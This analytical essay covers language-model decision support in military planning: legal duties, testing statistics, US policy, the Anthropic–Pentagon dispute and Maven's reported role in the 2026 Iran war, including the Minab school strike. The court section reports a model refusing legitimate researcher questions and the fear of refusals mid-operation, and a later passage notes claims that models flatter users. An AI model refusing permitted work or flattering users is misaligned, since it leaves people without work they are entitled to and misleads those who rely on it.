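Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision support can degrade the judgement needed to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch fears that states will come to treat probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment, and that the protection of civilians will gradually weaken. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect victims of war, has similar worries. Its chief legal officer says in a statement to the UN Security Council, *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield*, that the speed and scale of these systems might lead to rubber-stamping.

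A heavy workload can prevent proper review even when officers have no automation bias. Suppose that checking a recommendation properly takes ten minutes and that sixty arrive every hour. The headquarters then needs ten qualified reviewers working without a break. If it has only two, they can check 12, and the other 48 go through with little or no check. The remedy is to limit the pace of recommendations to what the reviewers can handle. That is hard to do in a campaign like the one against Iran, where Maven reportedly brought targets to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

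The best reply to concerns about hurried approval is that people deciding alone may do worse. In the Air Force's third DASH experiment, fewer than half of the options crews produced on their own were viable, though the organisers had put the crews under unusual strain. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar who was once a Navy intelligence officer, adds that the value of digital systems depends on the organisations using them, which can waste good technology or make up for weak technology.

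A short approval time can also be misleading, because the real judgement may have come earlier. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza, claimed operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later newspaper reporting, think this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

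If they are right, people did exercise control, but much of it lay in choosing a threshold. If the percentages are reliable, a commander who accepts targets at 80 per cent confidence has agreed in advance that about one in five of those near the threshold will be wrong. Reviewers can't reduce those errors by spending longer on each target unless the extra time brings new information. Kahn and colleagues make a related point that if standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them, and training the operators won't fix it.

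The comparison with unaided staffs also depends on whether one counts the error rate or the number of mistakes. Suppose a staff without the system approves 100 strikes a week and 10 per cent are mistakes, while a staff with it approves 1,000 and 3 per cent are mistakes. The error rate is lower with the system, but the number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 30 a week. Supporters could answer that a faster campaign may end sooner, or that the armed forces would have struck most of those targets eventually. Both answers may be true in a given war, but they need evidence from that war.

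The ICRC points out in its statement that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have not brought better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair challenge to promises that technology will make war less harmful to them. It doesn't establish that the software made outcomes worse, because those wars also differ from others in their aims, their rules and the population density of the areas where they are fought.

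Approval gives the reviewer real control in some headquarters and is a formality in others. It is more likely to give real control if the reviewer can get information that the system did not supply, and can reject a recommendation without having to explain to a superior why the number of strikes has dropped.

### What a commander must verify before an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has detailed rules on attacks, set out most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of the same duties.

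Under the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must take all feasible precautions, in their choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is.

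Suppose the system reports a mortar in a barn north of the bridge. The battalion commander has to find out whether the mortar is there, when anyone last saw it, and whether a family sleeps in the farmhouse next door. The commander must also consider whether the attack could wait until the family is out and whether a smaller weapon would do. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a platoon under fire can check less than a headquarters choosing a target for tomorrow.

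The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, applies these rules to decision support systems. In the ICRC's view, people must make the legal determinations, and the users, not the system, must comply with the law. The ICRC does not oppose these systems, and accepts that careful use of AI may help commanders consider more information and reduce harm. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. The ICRC also suggests building tools specifically to protect civilians, for example by tracking where they are or recognising the emblems on ambulances.

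The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends that the output never be the sole basis for a legal assessment. Users should check it against all other information reasonably available, and someone who launches an attack on the basis of the output alone acts as a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. If a review finds problems with a system, its use should be suspended until the developers have fixed and retested it. The ICRC would exclude these systems from nuclear command and from feeding targets directly to weapons that attack people autonomously. It calls these recommendations preliminary, and they are not binding on states, although several restate existing duties that are.

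Cross-checking is harder when one platform holds all the information, because an officer who compares the model's summary with the map may be looking at the same record twice. If both draw on one shepherd's report about a barn, the officer may mistake it for two reports. A new drone flight over the barn would provide an independent check.

### Reasonable reliance on a machine

Commanders have always acted on other people's reports, and courts do not judge them by hindsight. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. No settled version of this test exists for advice from a language model.

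A system's high accuracy would not be enough to satisfy a commander's duty to do what is feasible to check a target. Suppose a system is right for 95 per cent of targets, and a commander has an hour to spare and a drone overhead. Failing to send the drone to look would be hard to defend, because doing so was feasible. A commander under mortar fire with no drone might reasonably act on the same system's recommendation.

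Accuracy figures can also mislead. Suppose a program sorts 2,000 buildings, of which 100 are military, and classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the military buildings, but also 5 per cent of the 1,900 civilian ones, which is another 95. Half the buildings on its target list are therefore civilian. A commander who knows only that the program is "95 per cent accurate" can't judge whether it is reasonable to rely on the list.

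These systems may also change what a commander ought to have expected. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that the rules on attacks stay the same but that the software shapes what decision-makers can anticipate and later justify. If the screen showed that a power line feeds a hospital, a commander can hardly claim that the blackout was unforeseeable. But a commander cannot safely assume that a blank space on the map is empty, because a clinic there may be missing from the data. One could go further and argue that a commander with a reliable tool for locating civilians, and time to use it, has a duty to do so.

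### Who answers when the advice was wrong

A commander who approves an attack remains accountable for it, but that does not always mean punishment. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and courts have disagreed over whether recklessness is enough. An officer who honestly believed a wrong report is usually not guilty of this crime, whether the report came from a scout or a model. National military law can still punish negligence, and the state is responsible for violations by its forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Senior commanders can also be liable if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes.

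Critics of military AI describe an accountability gap, in which the officer blames the software and the supplier says the officer made the decision. The gap is older than AI, since bad human intelligence has always led to deaths for which nobody went to prison. But a planning system involves more people in each decision, such as the person who set the threshold, the person who left an old record in place, and the staff of the company that recently updated the model.

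Suppliers' liability is unsettled. In October 2026 the ICRC's law and policy blog ran an article on whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable as accomplices under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The court tries individuals, not companies, and the statute's ordinary rule on assistance requires that the person meant to help the crime happen. This intent would be hard to prove against an engineer whose product was merely faulty.

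Good records would make it easier to establish who did what. At a 2026 conference on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 80 participating states signed non-binding recommendations that included documenting decisions, so that accountability for the use of automated weapons stays traceable, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. That recommendation concerns weapons, but a planning system could keep the same kind of log. It would need to include the recommendation as the officer saw it, the model version, the sources the officer opened and the time of approval. If the log showed an approval after four seconds with none of the cited reports opened, the officer would have to point to checks somebody else had made earlier, or explain why none were feasible.

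## Testing a system and authorising its use

Before a headquarters starts using a planning system, somebody has to measure how often it makes mistakes, such as putting a platoon on the wrong bank of a river. An officer with ten minutes to check a plan can't find this out, so a commander who relies on the system is also relying on the people who tested it.

### What to ask for before buying

Suppliers choose the cases for their own demonstrations, so a buyer should bring its own cases, preferably planning problems from past exercises with the inconsistencies left in, such as an order that contradicts its annex or a village spelled three ways. The buyer should keep some of these secret, because a supplier that knows the test can tune the system to pass it, perhaps without meaning to.

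Experienced officers should plan the same cases with the same information and deadline. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether 80 per cent sound plans is a good result. The Air Force's crews in Las Vegas were a weak baseline because the problems were unfamiliar to them. A group with a shared map and a search tool but no language model would also be worth testing, since the map may account for much of the time that Maven saves. If this group does as well as the one with the model, the buyer need not pay for the model.

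The judges have to agree on what makes a plan sound before they see any. The Army's criteria, such as feasibility, are a start, but judges need specific questions they can answer, such as whether the reserve can reach the hills in forty minutes. Two judges should grade each plan separately, without knowing whether software wrote it. If they disagree about one plan in five, a gap of two or three percentage points between the system's scores and the staff's means very little.

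Some test cases should contain outdated or planted information, such as an engineer's report from before a flood or a false story about mortars. The testers should write down beforehand what a good answer would include, or they will be tempted to give credit for any cautious-sounding sentence. Other cases should contain no errors, because a system that warned about every report would catch all the bad ones and still be useless. The testers should run each case several times and reword the question, since a model's advice can vary between runs and with the wording.

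The most important test assesses the orders that staff would sign with the system's help, since that is how the headquarters will use it. A system that usually drafts good plans could still make a headquarters worse if officers stop checking them. Volunteers in Price and colleagues' study had credible advice but did no better with it.

The buyer has to run the tests again after a change of model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Claude model on a military network can't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it from outside. The model changes only when the buyer installs a different one, so the buyer knows when to retest. But a headquarters can also change how the system behaves without changing the model, by editing its standing instructions or connecting a new tool. Those changes call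 for at least a short rerun of the tests.

The same ruling contains a rare public description of how the Pentagon tests language models. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, it and outside cloud companies test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real uses and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. It doesn't include the number of prompts or a pass mark, so it is good evidence that testing happens but not that the tests would catch many problems.

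### A hundred clean runs

A system that makes a serious mistake in one case in a hundred, on average, would still get through 100 test cases without one 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

If a system completes 100 test runs without a failure, the buyer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.97^100, or just under 5 per cent, which is the level below which statisticians usually treat a result as unlikely. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, the buyer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and more if one fails.

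| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 100 | about 160 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

In a headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations a day, a failure rate of 3 per cent would mean 30 bad ones daily, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean one. Testers have to decide before testing starts how many runs to do and how many failures they will tolerate. Otherwise they can keep running tests after a failure and stop as soon as the results look good.

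The arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the work the system will do. Running five scenarios twenty times each produces 100 runs but covers only five situations. If the system always fails in one situation out of twenty, perhaps whenever a river is in flood, five scenarios picked at random have a 77 per cent chance of missing the fault. The judges must also notice every failure. If they overlook one in five, 3,000 runs with no recorded failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 0.125 per cent.

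Testing on this scale takes a lot of labour. Two judges who each spend ten minutes per plan on 3,000 plans need 1,000 hours between them. Ordinary software can do some of the checking, such as whether a route enters a forbidden zone, but it can't judge whether a plan suits the commander's intent. Testers can also find faults faster by concentrating on hard cases, but the failure rate they measure will then apply only to those cases. For the rarest and worst failures, it is often easier to limit the damage, for example by not giving an agent permission to send orders, than to prove that the failures won't happen.

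### The American rules

The Pentagon's current policy dates from 9 January 2026, when it issued an AI strategy based on the idea that "speed wins". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, summarises its terms. In future purchases, the Pentagon is to treat a supplier's ability to deliver its latest models for military use within 30 days of public release as a primary criterion. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including the department's own rules on testing and certification. Contracts for AI services were to allow "any lawful use" by 8 July, 180 days after the strategy was issued.

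President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and makes assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and should follow the law. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month but names no office to provide this assurance and directs no money to it.

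The best-known American policy on military AI, Directive 3000.09, mostly doesn't apply to planning systems because it covers autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and developers must test weapons realistically and retest them after changes. Software that finds or ranks targets can come under the directive as part of a weapon. But the directive doesn't require tests for a program that only advises a headquarters, for example on where to put a missile launcher or whether to start a campaign. The Pentagon can also amend or waive the directive, since it is departmental policy and not a statute.

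The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, which is in charge of much of this work, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The change followed an executive order of 29 September that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's mission and programmes stay the same, and the order defines the new term as covering the same technology as the old one. A contract for a "super intelligence" planning tool may therefore describe an ordinary language model.

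NATO's rules are broader and vaguer. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for using AI in defence, which cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, the ability to switch a system off, and bias. They apply to planning tools as well as weapons. Under the reliability principle, every application should have a well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout its life. This is a better starting point for a planning system than Directive 3000.09, but the principles set no pass mark and leave certification to existing NATO and national procedures. The reliability principle is also awkward to apply to a general assistant, which might both summarise reports and judge wargames. A headquarters would have to list those uses and test the assistant for each one.

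### Is a month long enough?

The case for speed starts with how quickly models improve. A headquarters that tests a model for a year will end up with a year-old model, and old models make mistakes too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the leading model changes every month and that troops lose out if theirs has fallen behind. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes an unnamed official who says they get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the policy but still think the Pentagon was right to remove many of the old barriers.

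A newer model can be worse than an older one in some respects. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 reports obstacles less reliably than GPT-6 Astra. A staff that replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 without testing it could get better plans but less reliable warnings about obstacles.

Kane and Chaudhry's main complaint is that evaluation has not kept up with adoption. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one AI supplier on its most secret networks to eight, and they say it did not add enough testers, facilities or lawyers to match. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its leading AI projects, which include Agent Network. They think rushing is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified and then stop using it.

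Their evidence is mostly the absence of public information. The Pentagon may be testing more than it reveals, and the California ruling suggests it does test each new model. They also write that generative models "change constantly", which is true of the companies' products but not of the copy installed on a secret network. Still, it is fair to expect the Pentagon to supply the evidence, because it is asking people to trust systems for which it has published no test results.

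The one-month deadline could be met if the test cases were ready, since nine officers could do the 1,000 hours of judging in about three weeks. If eight suppliers each released three models a year, judging them all would take 24,000 hours, or roughly 14 officers working full time, for one kind of planning task. That is a small commitment for an organisation with three million people, but it requires a permanent team with its own test cases, because a team that starts from nothing whenever a company announces a model will not finish in a month.

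The strategy's measures may matter more. The AI office has to report monthly on how fast the leading projects deploy and update their systems. Like a count of patrols flown, this measures work done. Unless someone also reports the share of faulty plans, officials have a reason to shorten the tests and none to lengthen them. The waiver board has the same incentive, because its job is to remove barriers and anyone waiting for the software will see a good test as one.

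### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The biggest public dispute over military language models was about a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in March 2026 Claude was still the only large model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*.

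In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, Anthropic thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address.

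Neither restriction stopped a headquarters from using Claude to plan. The Pentagon's version of the policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that it had no interest in either forbidden use, which he described as mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The quarrel was mainly about who would decide what was allowed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier holding a veto, and Michael later described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

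On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The designation was formally issued on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

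### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon gets its AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

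On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond. The law at issue in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a company can decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful uses of a system that troops depend on. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it gives much less support for forbidding a firm that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department.

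Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority held that the law does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could get people killed, and the majority found that fear reasonable. The majority also concluded that the designation was a response to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's criticism. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

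The refusals seem to be the ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic and the agency resolved the problem. The episode is weak evidence about the model on the Pentagon's networks.

The general worry about refusals is sounder, and the sample-size arithmetic partly supports it. A model that refuses one legitimate request in 1,000 would get through a test of 100 requests without a refusal about nine times out of ten. But this risk applies to every supplier's model, whether or not its maker has written limits into a contract. The remedy is to count refusals as failures in testing and give officers another way to do the job.

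For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. The request was still pending in late November.

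### What a supplier's limits can do

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were only contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, switch the model off or enforce its policy by technical means. If an officer had broken the rules on a secret network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist. A contract like this gives the supplier grounds to complain or leave, and gives Pentagon lawyers terms to cite, but it can't block a prohibited use as it happens.

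Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. On their face, these restrictions are at least as broad as the two that Anthropic lost its contract over. The Pentagon may have accepted them because the detailed wording lets it decide when they apply, or because the argument with Anthropic had become personal, but the public summary doesn't show which.

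The ruling in Washington may make suppliers more careful about what they put in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply-chain risk as well. A more immediate concern for buyers of planning software is that suppliers, who know a good deal about where their models fail, may keep quiet about it if warnings can lose them business. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning about reliability.

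The Pentagon had also made itself dependent on one model, and Michael called being "solely reliant" on it a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Moving off it took longer than the six months allowed, which ran out in late August. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, that the rest should follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, and neither users' preferences nor a model's speed is evidence that its plans are sound.

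Having eight suppliers reduces the risk that one company's decision or one bad release leaves a headquarters without a usable model, but the models aren't interchangeable. The models in Payne's crisis games behaved differently, so a staff that moves from Claude to ChatGPT may get different advice about when to escalate, even though the screen looks the same. A headquarters should keep a second model that it has already tested on its own cases. In March 2026 the Pentagon had no such spare on its classified systems, and it was still using Claude in the war with Iran after ordering its removal.

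## What happened when such a system was used in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days. In June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum that included a ceasefire, but in July the US bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the strait.

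Central Command used Maven, which then included Claude, to help run the campaign, even though President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products hours before the first strikes. The war is the largest test so far of a language model in a military planning system, but it is hard to learn from because the Pentagon has published figures about targets and almost nothing about what the model wrote.

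### What Maven did, and who says so

Named officials have described Maven's work only in outline. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a 12 March speech by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Most of the detail comes from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously. Anews, a Turkish outlet, relays the Washington Post's account, and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds points from the Guardian.

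| Reported use | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Combining radar, satellite, drone and intercepted-signal data in one picture | Official (Stanley, in Klare) |
| Choosing the unit best placed to strike a target, and drafting its line of attack and weapons | Official (Stanley, in Klare) |
| Proposing hundreds of targets before the war, with coordinates, and ranking them by importance | Unnamed sources (Anews) |
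| Assessing the results of strikes | Unnamed sources (Anews) |
| Suggesting weapons according to stocks and past performance, and checking the legal grounds | Guardian report (The Decoder) |
| Using Claude to search and summarise intelligence reports | One unnamed source (CBS News) |
| Making the speed and scale of the strikes possible | Inferred by an outside scholar |

Only the CBS source describes Claude separately from the rest of Maven. That source describes a modest role for Claude and says people still run the targeting. The Post's sources describe the two together, so the ranking of targets might have come from Claude, from Maven's older recommendation software or from both.

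Later accounts have blurred the distinction between the targets the system proposed and those American forces struck. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Anews's account of the Post's report, the combined system proposed hundreds of targets, and American forces struck 1,000.

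A court filing has made it even less clear which model did what. In June, Stanley supplied a sworn statement as the government tried to have a court dismiss a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, he credited Maven with helping to deliver "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that he called this a testament to the efficiency of xAI's model, Grok. Yet in March, CBS had reported that Claude was the only large model running on the Pentagon's classified systems. Either Grok was already in use somewhere that CBS didn't know about, or Stanley credited it with results from before it arrived. He also had a reason to praise Grok, since the government was defending xAI's power supply.

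Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. He did not say how long they had for each decision, or how many recommendations they turned down.

### A thousand targets in a day, then about 320

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). On 8 April the White House said the forces had hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

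These are counts of targets. Kane and Chaudhry call the total "13,000 total strikes", and Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* refers to 13,000 airstrikes, although it quotes Stanley as saying "13,000 targets in 38 days". The number of strikes can differ a lot from the number of targets, because one bunker may need three bombs and one aircraft may hit four trucks in a single flight. Neither count measures how many targets were destroyed, or how many were what the planners thought they were.

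Cooper called the opening assault nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. Craig Jones, who lectures on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Jones studies targeting, and his guess is reasonable, but he inferred AI's role from the speed and volume of the strikes, which could have other causes. The US had more than twenty years to improve its weapons and networks after 2003, and it chose when the war would start, so planners could prepare the first day's targets in advance.

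The official figures give some reason to doubt that finding targets limited the campaign. US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day, roughly 330 a day for the next three days, and the remaining 11,000 over 34 days, or about 320 a day. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book, *Project Maven*, for the claim that the programme has since raised the speed of targeting to 5,000 targets a day. If Maven could do even a fifth of that in March, it could propose targets about three times as fast as US forces were hitting them. In that case, aircraft, missiles, approvals or a shortage of worthwhile targets must have limited the rate of strikes.

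A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven on classified networks rose 89 per cent in a month, and that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. That was a rise of 4,425 per cent, which implies a starting point of about 440 million. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user uses up to 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak equals the daily use of some 80,000 such people. But an agent that rereads a long file at every step can use tokens far faster than a person typing questions. The figures show that Maven's language tools were heavily used, but not whether their output was right or whether anyone acted on it.

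Nobody has reported comparing target lists prepared with and without Claude, so its own contribution is unmeasured. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, thinks AI cut the work from days to hours. He told CBS that the US could still have fought the war without AI, though that would have been "less desirable".

### Planning beyond the strikes

When Stanley said in March that Maven generated courses of action, he meant instructions for which unit should carry out a strike, from what direction and with what weapon. Planning a campaign involves larger questions, such as where to put ships and air defences, how many interceptor missiles to hold back, and what to do if Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz.

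In their public accounts, the officials do not describe Maven or Claude advising on any of those questions. The Pentagon's spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can draft courses of action from libraries of intelligence reports, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. CSIS lists "deliberate planning" among the functions in Palantir's documentation, but this doesn't establish that Central Command used that function in this war.

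Some evidence suggests that the wider planning function was incomplete. In September Stanley told a conference that the war had revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the Pentagon was still working to add the readiness and disposition of forces, supply chains, and modelling and simulation to Maven. A planning system would need these to recommend positions and test them. The gap had practical consequences if it contributed to the shortage of interceptors. In July General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly warned Trump that the dwindling supply could leave American troops and their allies exposed.

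Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* argues that AI helped with operations but was bad at strategy, because language models lack a deep understanding of the world, do poorly in new situations and flatter their users. He starts from a remark he overheard from a diplomat who presumed that the US had used AI in its strategy. But senior officials may just as well have decided on the war and its aims without consulting Claude. Without evidence that anyone asked a model for a strategy, the outcome of the war can't show that models are bad at giving one.

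### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

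Sources disagree about how many people died. In the first days, Iranian state media reported 165 deaths. In March, Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers, while Breaking Defense gave at least 175 dead. Bloomberg's investigation put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In November, O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gave 156 dead, including 120 children. That same month, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) relayed a report by Iran's Press TV of 168 dead, including 123 children.

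Recent counts of children are close to one another, but the totals vary more. Some of the confusion comes from careless repetition. An Iranian embassy, for example, described the total of 168 as "168 innocent children" in posts quoted by NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026). International journalists had almost no access to the area in the first days, and an Iranian diplomat says searchers never found some of the bodies.

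People briefed on the preliminary inquiry said in March that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An American analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The people choosing targets may never have seen the analyst's note, so it was probably not ignored, though O'Connor mentions reports of "ignored warnings".

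According to the officials in Bloomberg's investigation, the school was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why those people expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

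Palantir's reply may describe its contract correctly, but the age of the records could still have gone unchecked if the analysts thought the software checked it and the software's makers thought the analysts did. Showing the date of last observation beside each target might have exposed such a misunderstanding, though the public accounts don't describe what the screen displayed.

The Pentagon's civilian harm teams did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Bloomberg notes that it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the school, but a reviewer who mapped the civilian buildings around the base would have had a good chance of noticing a playground.

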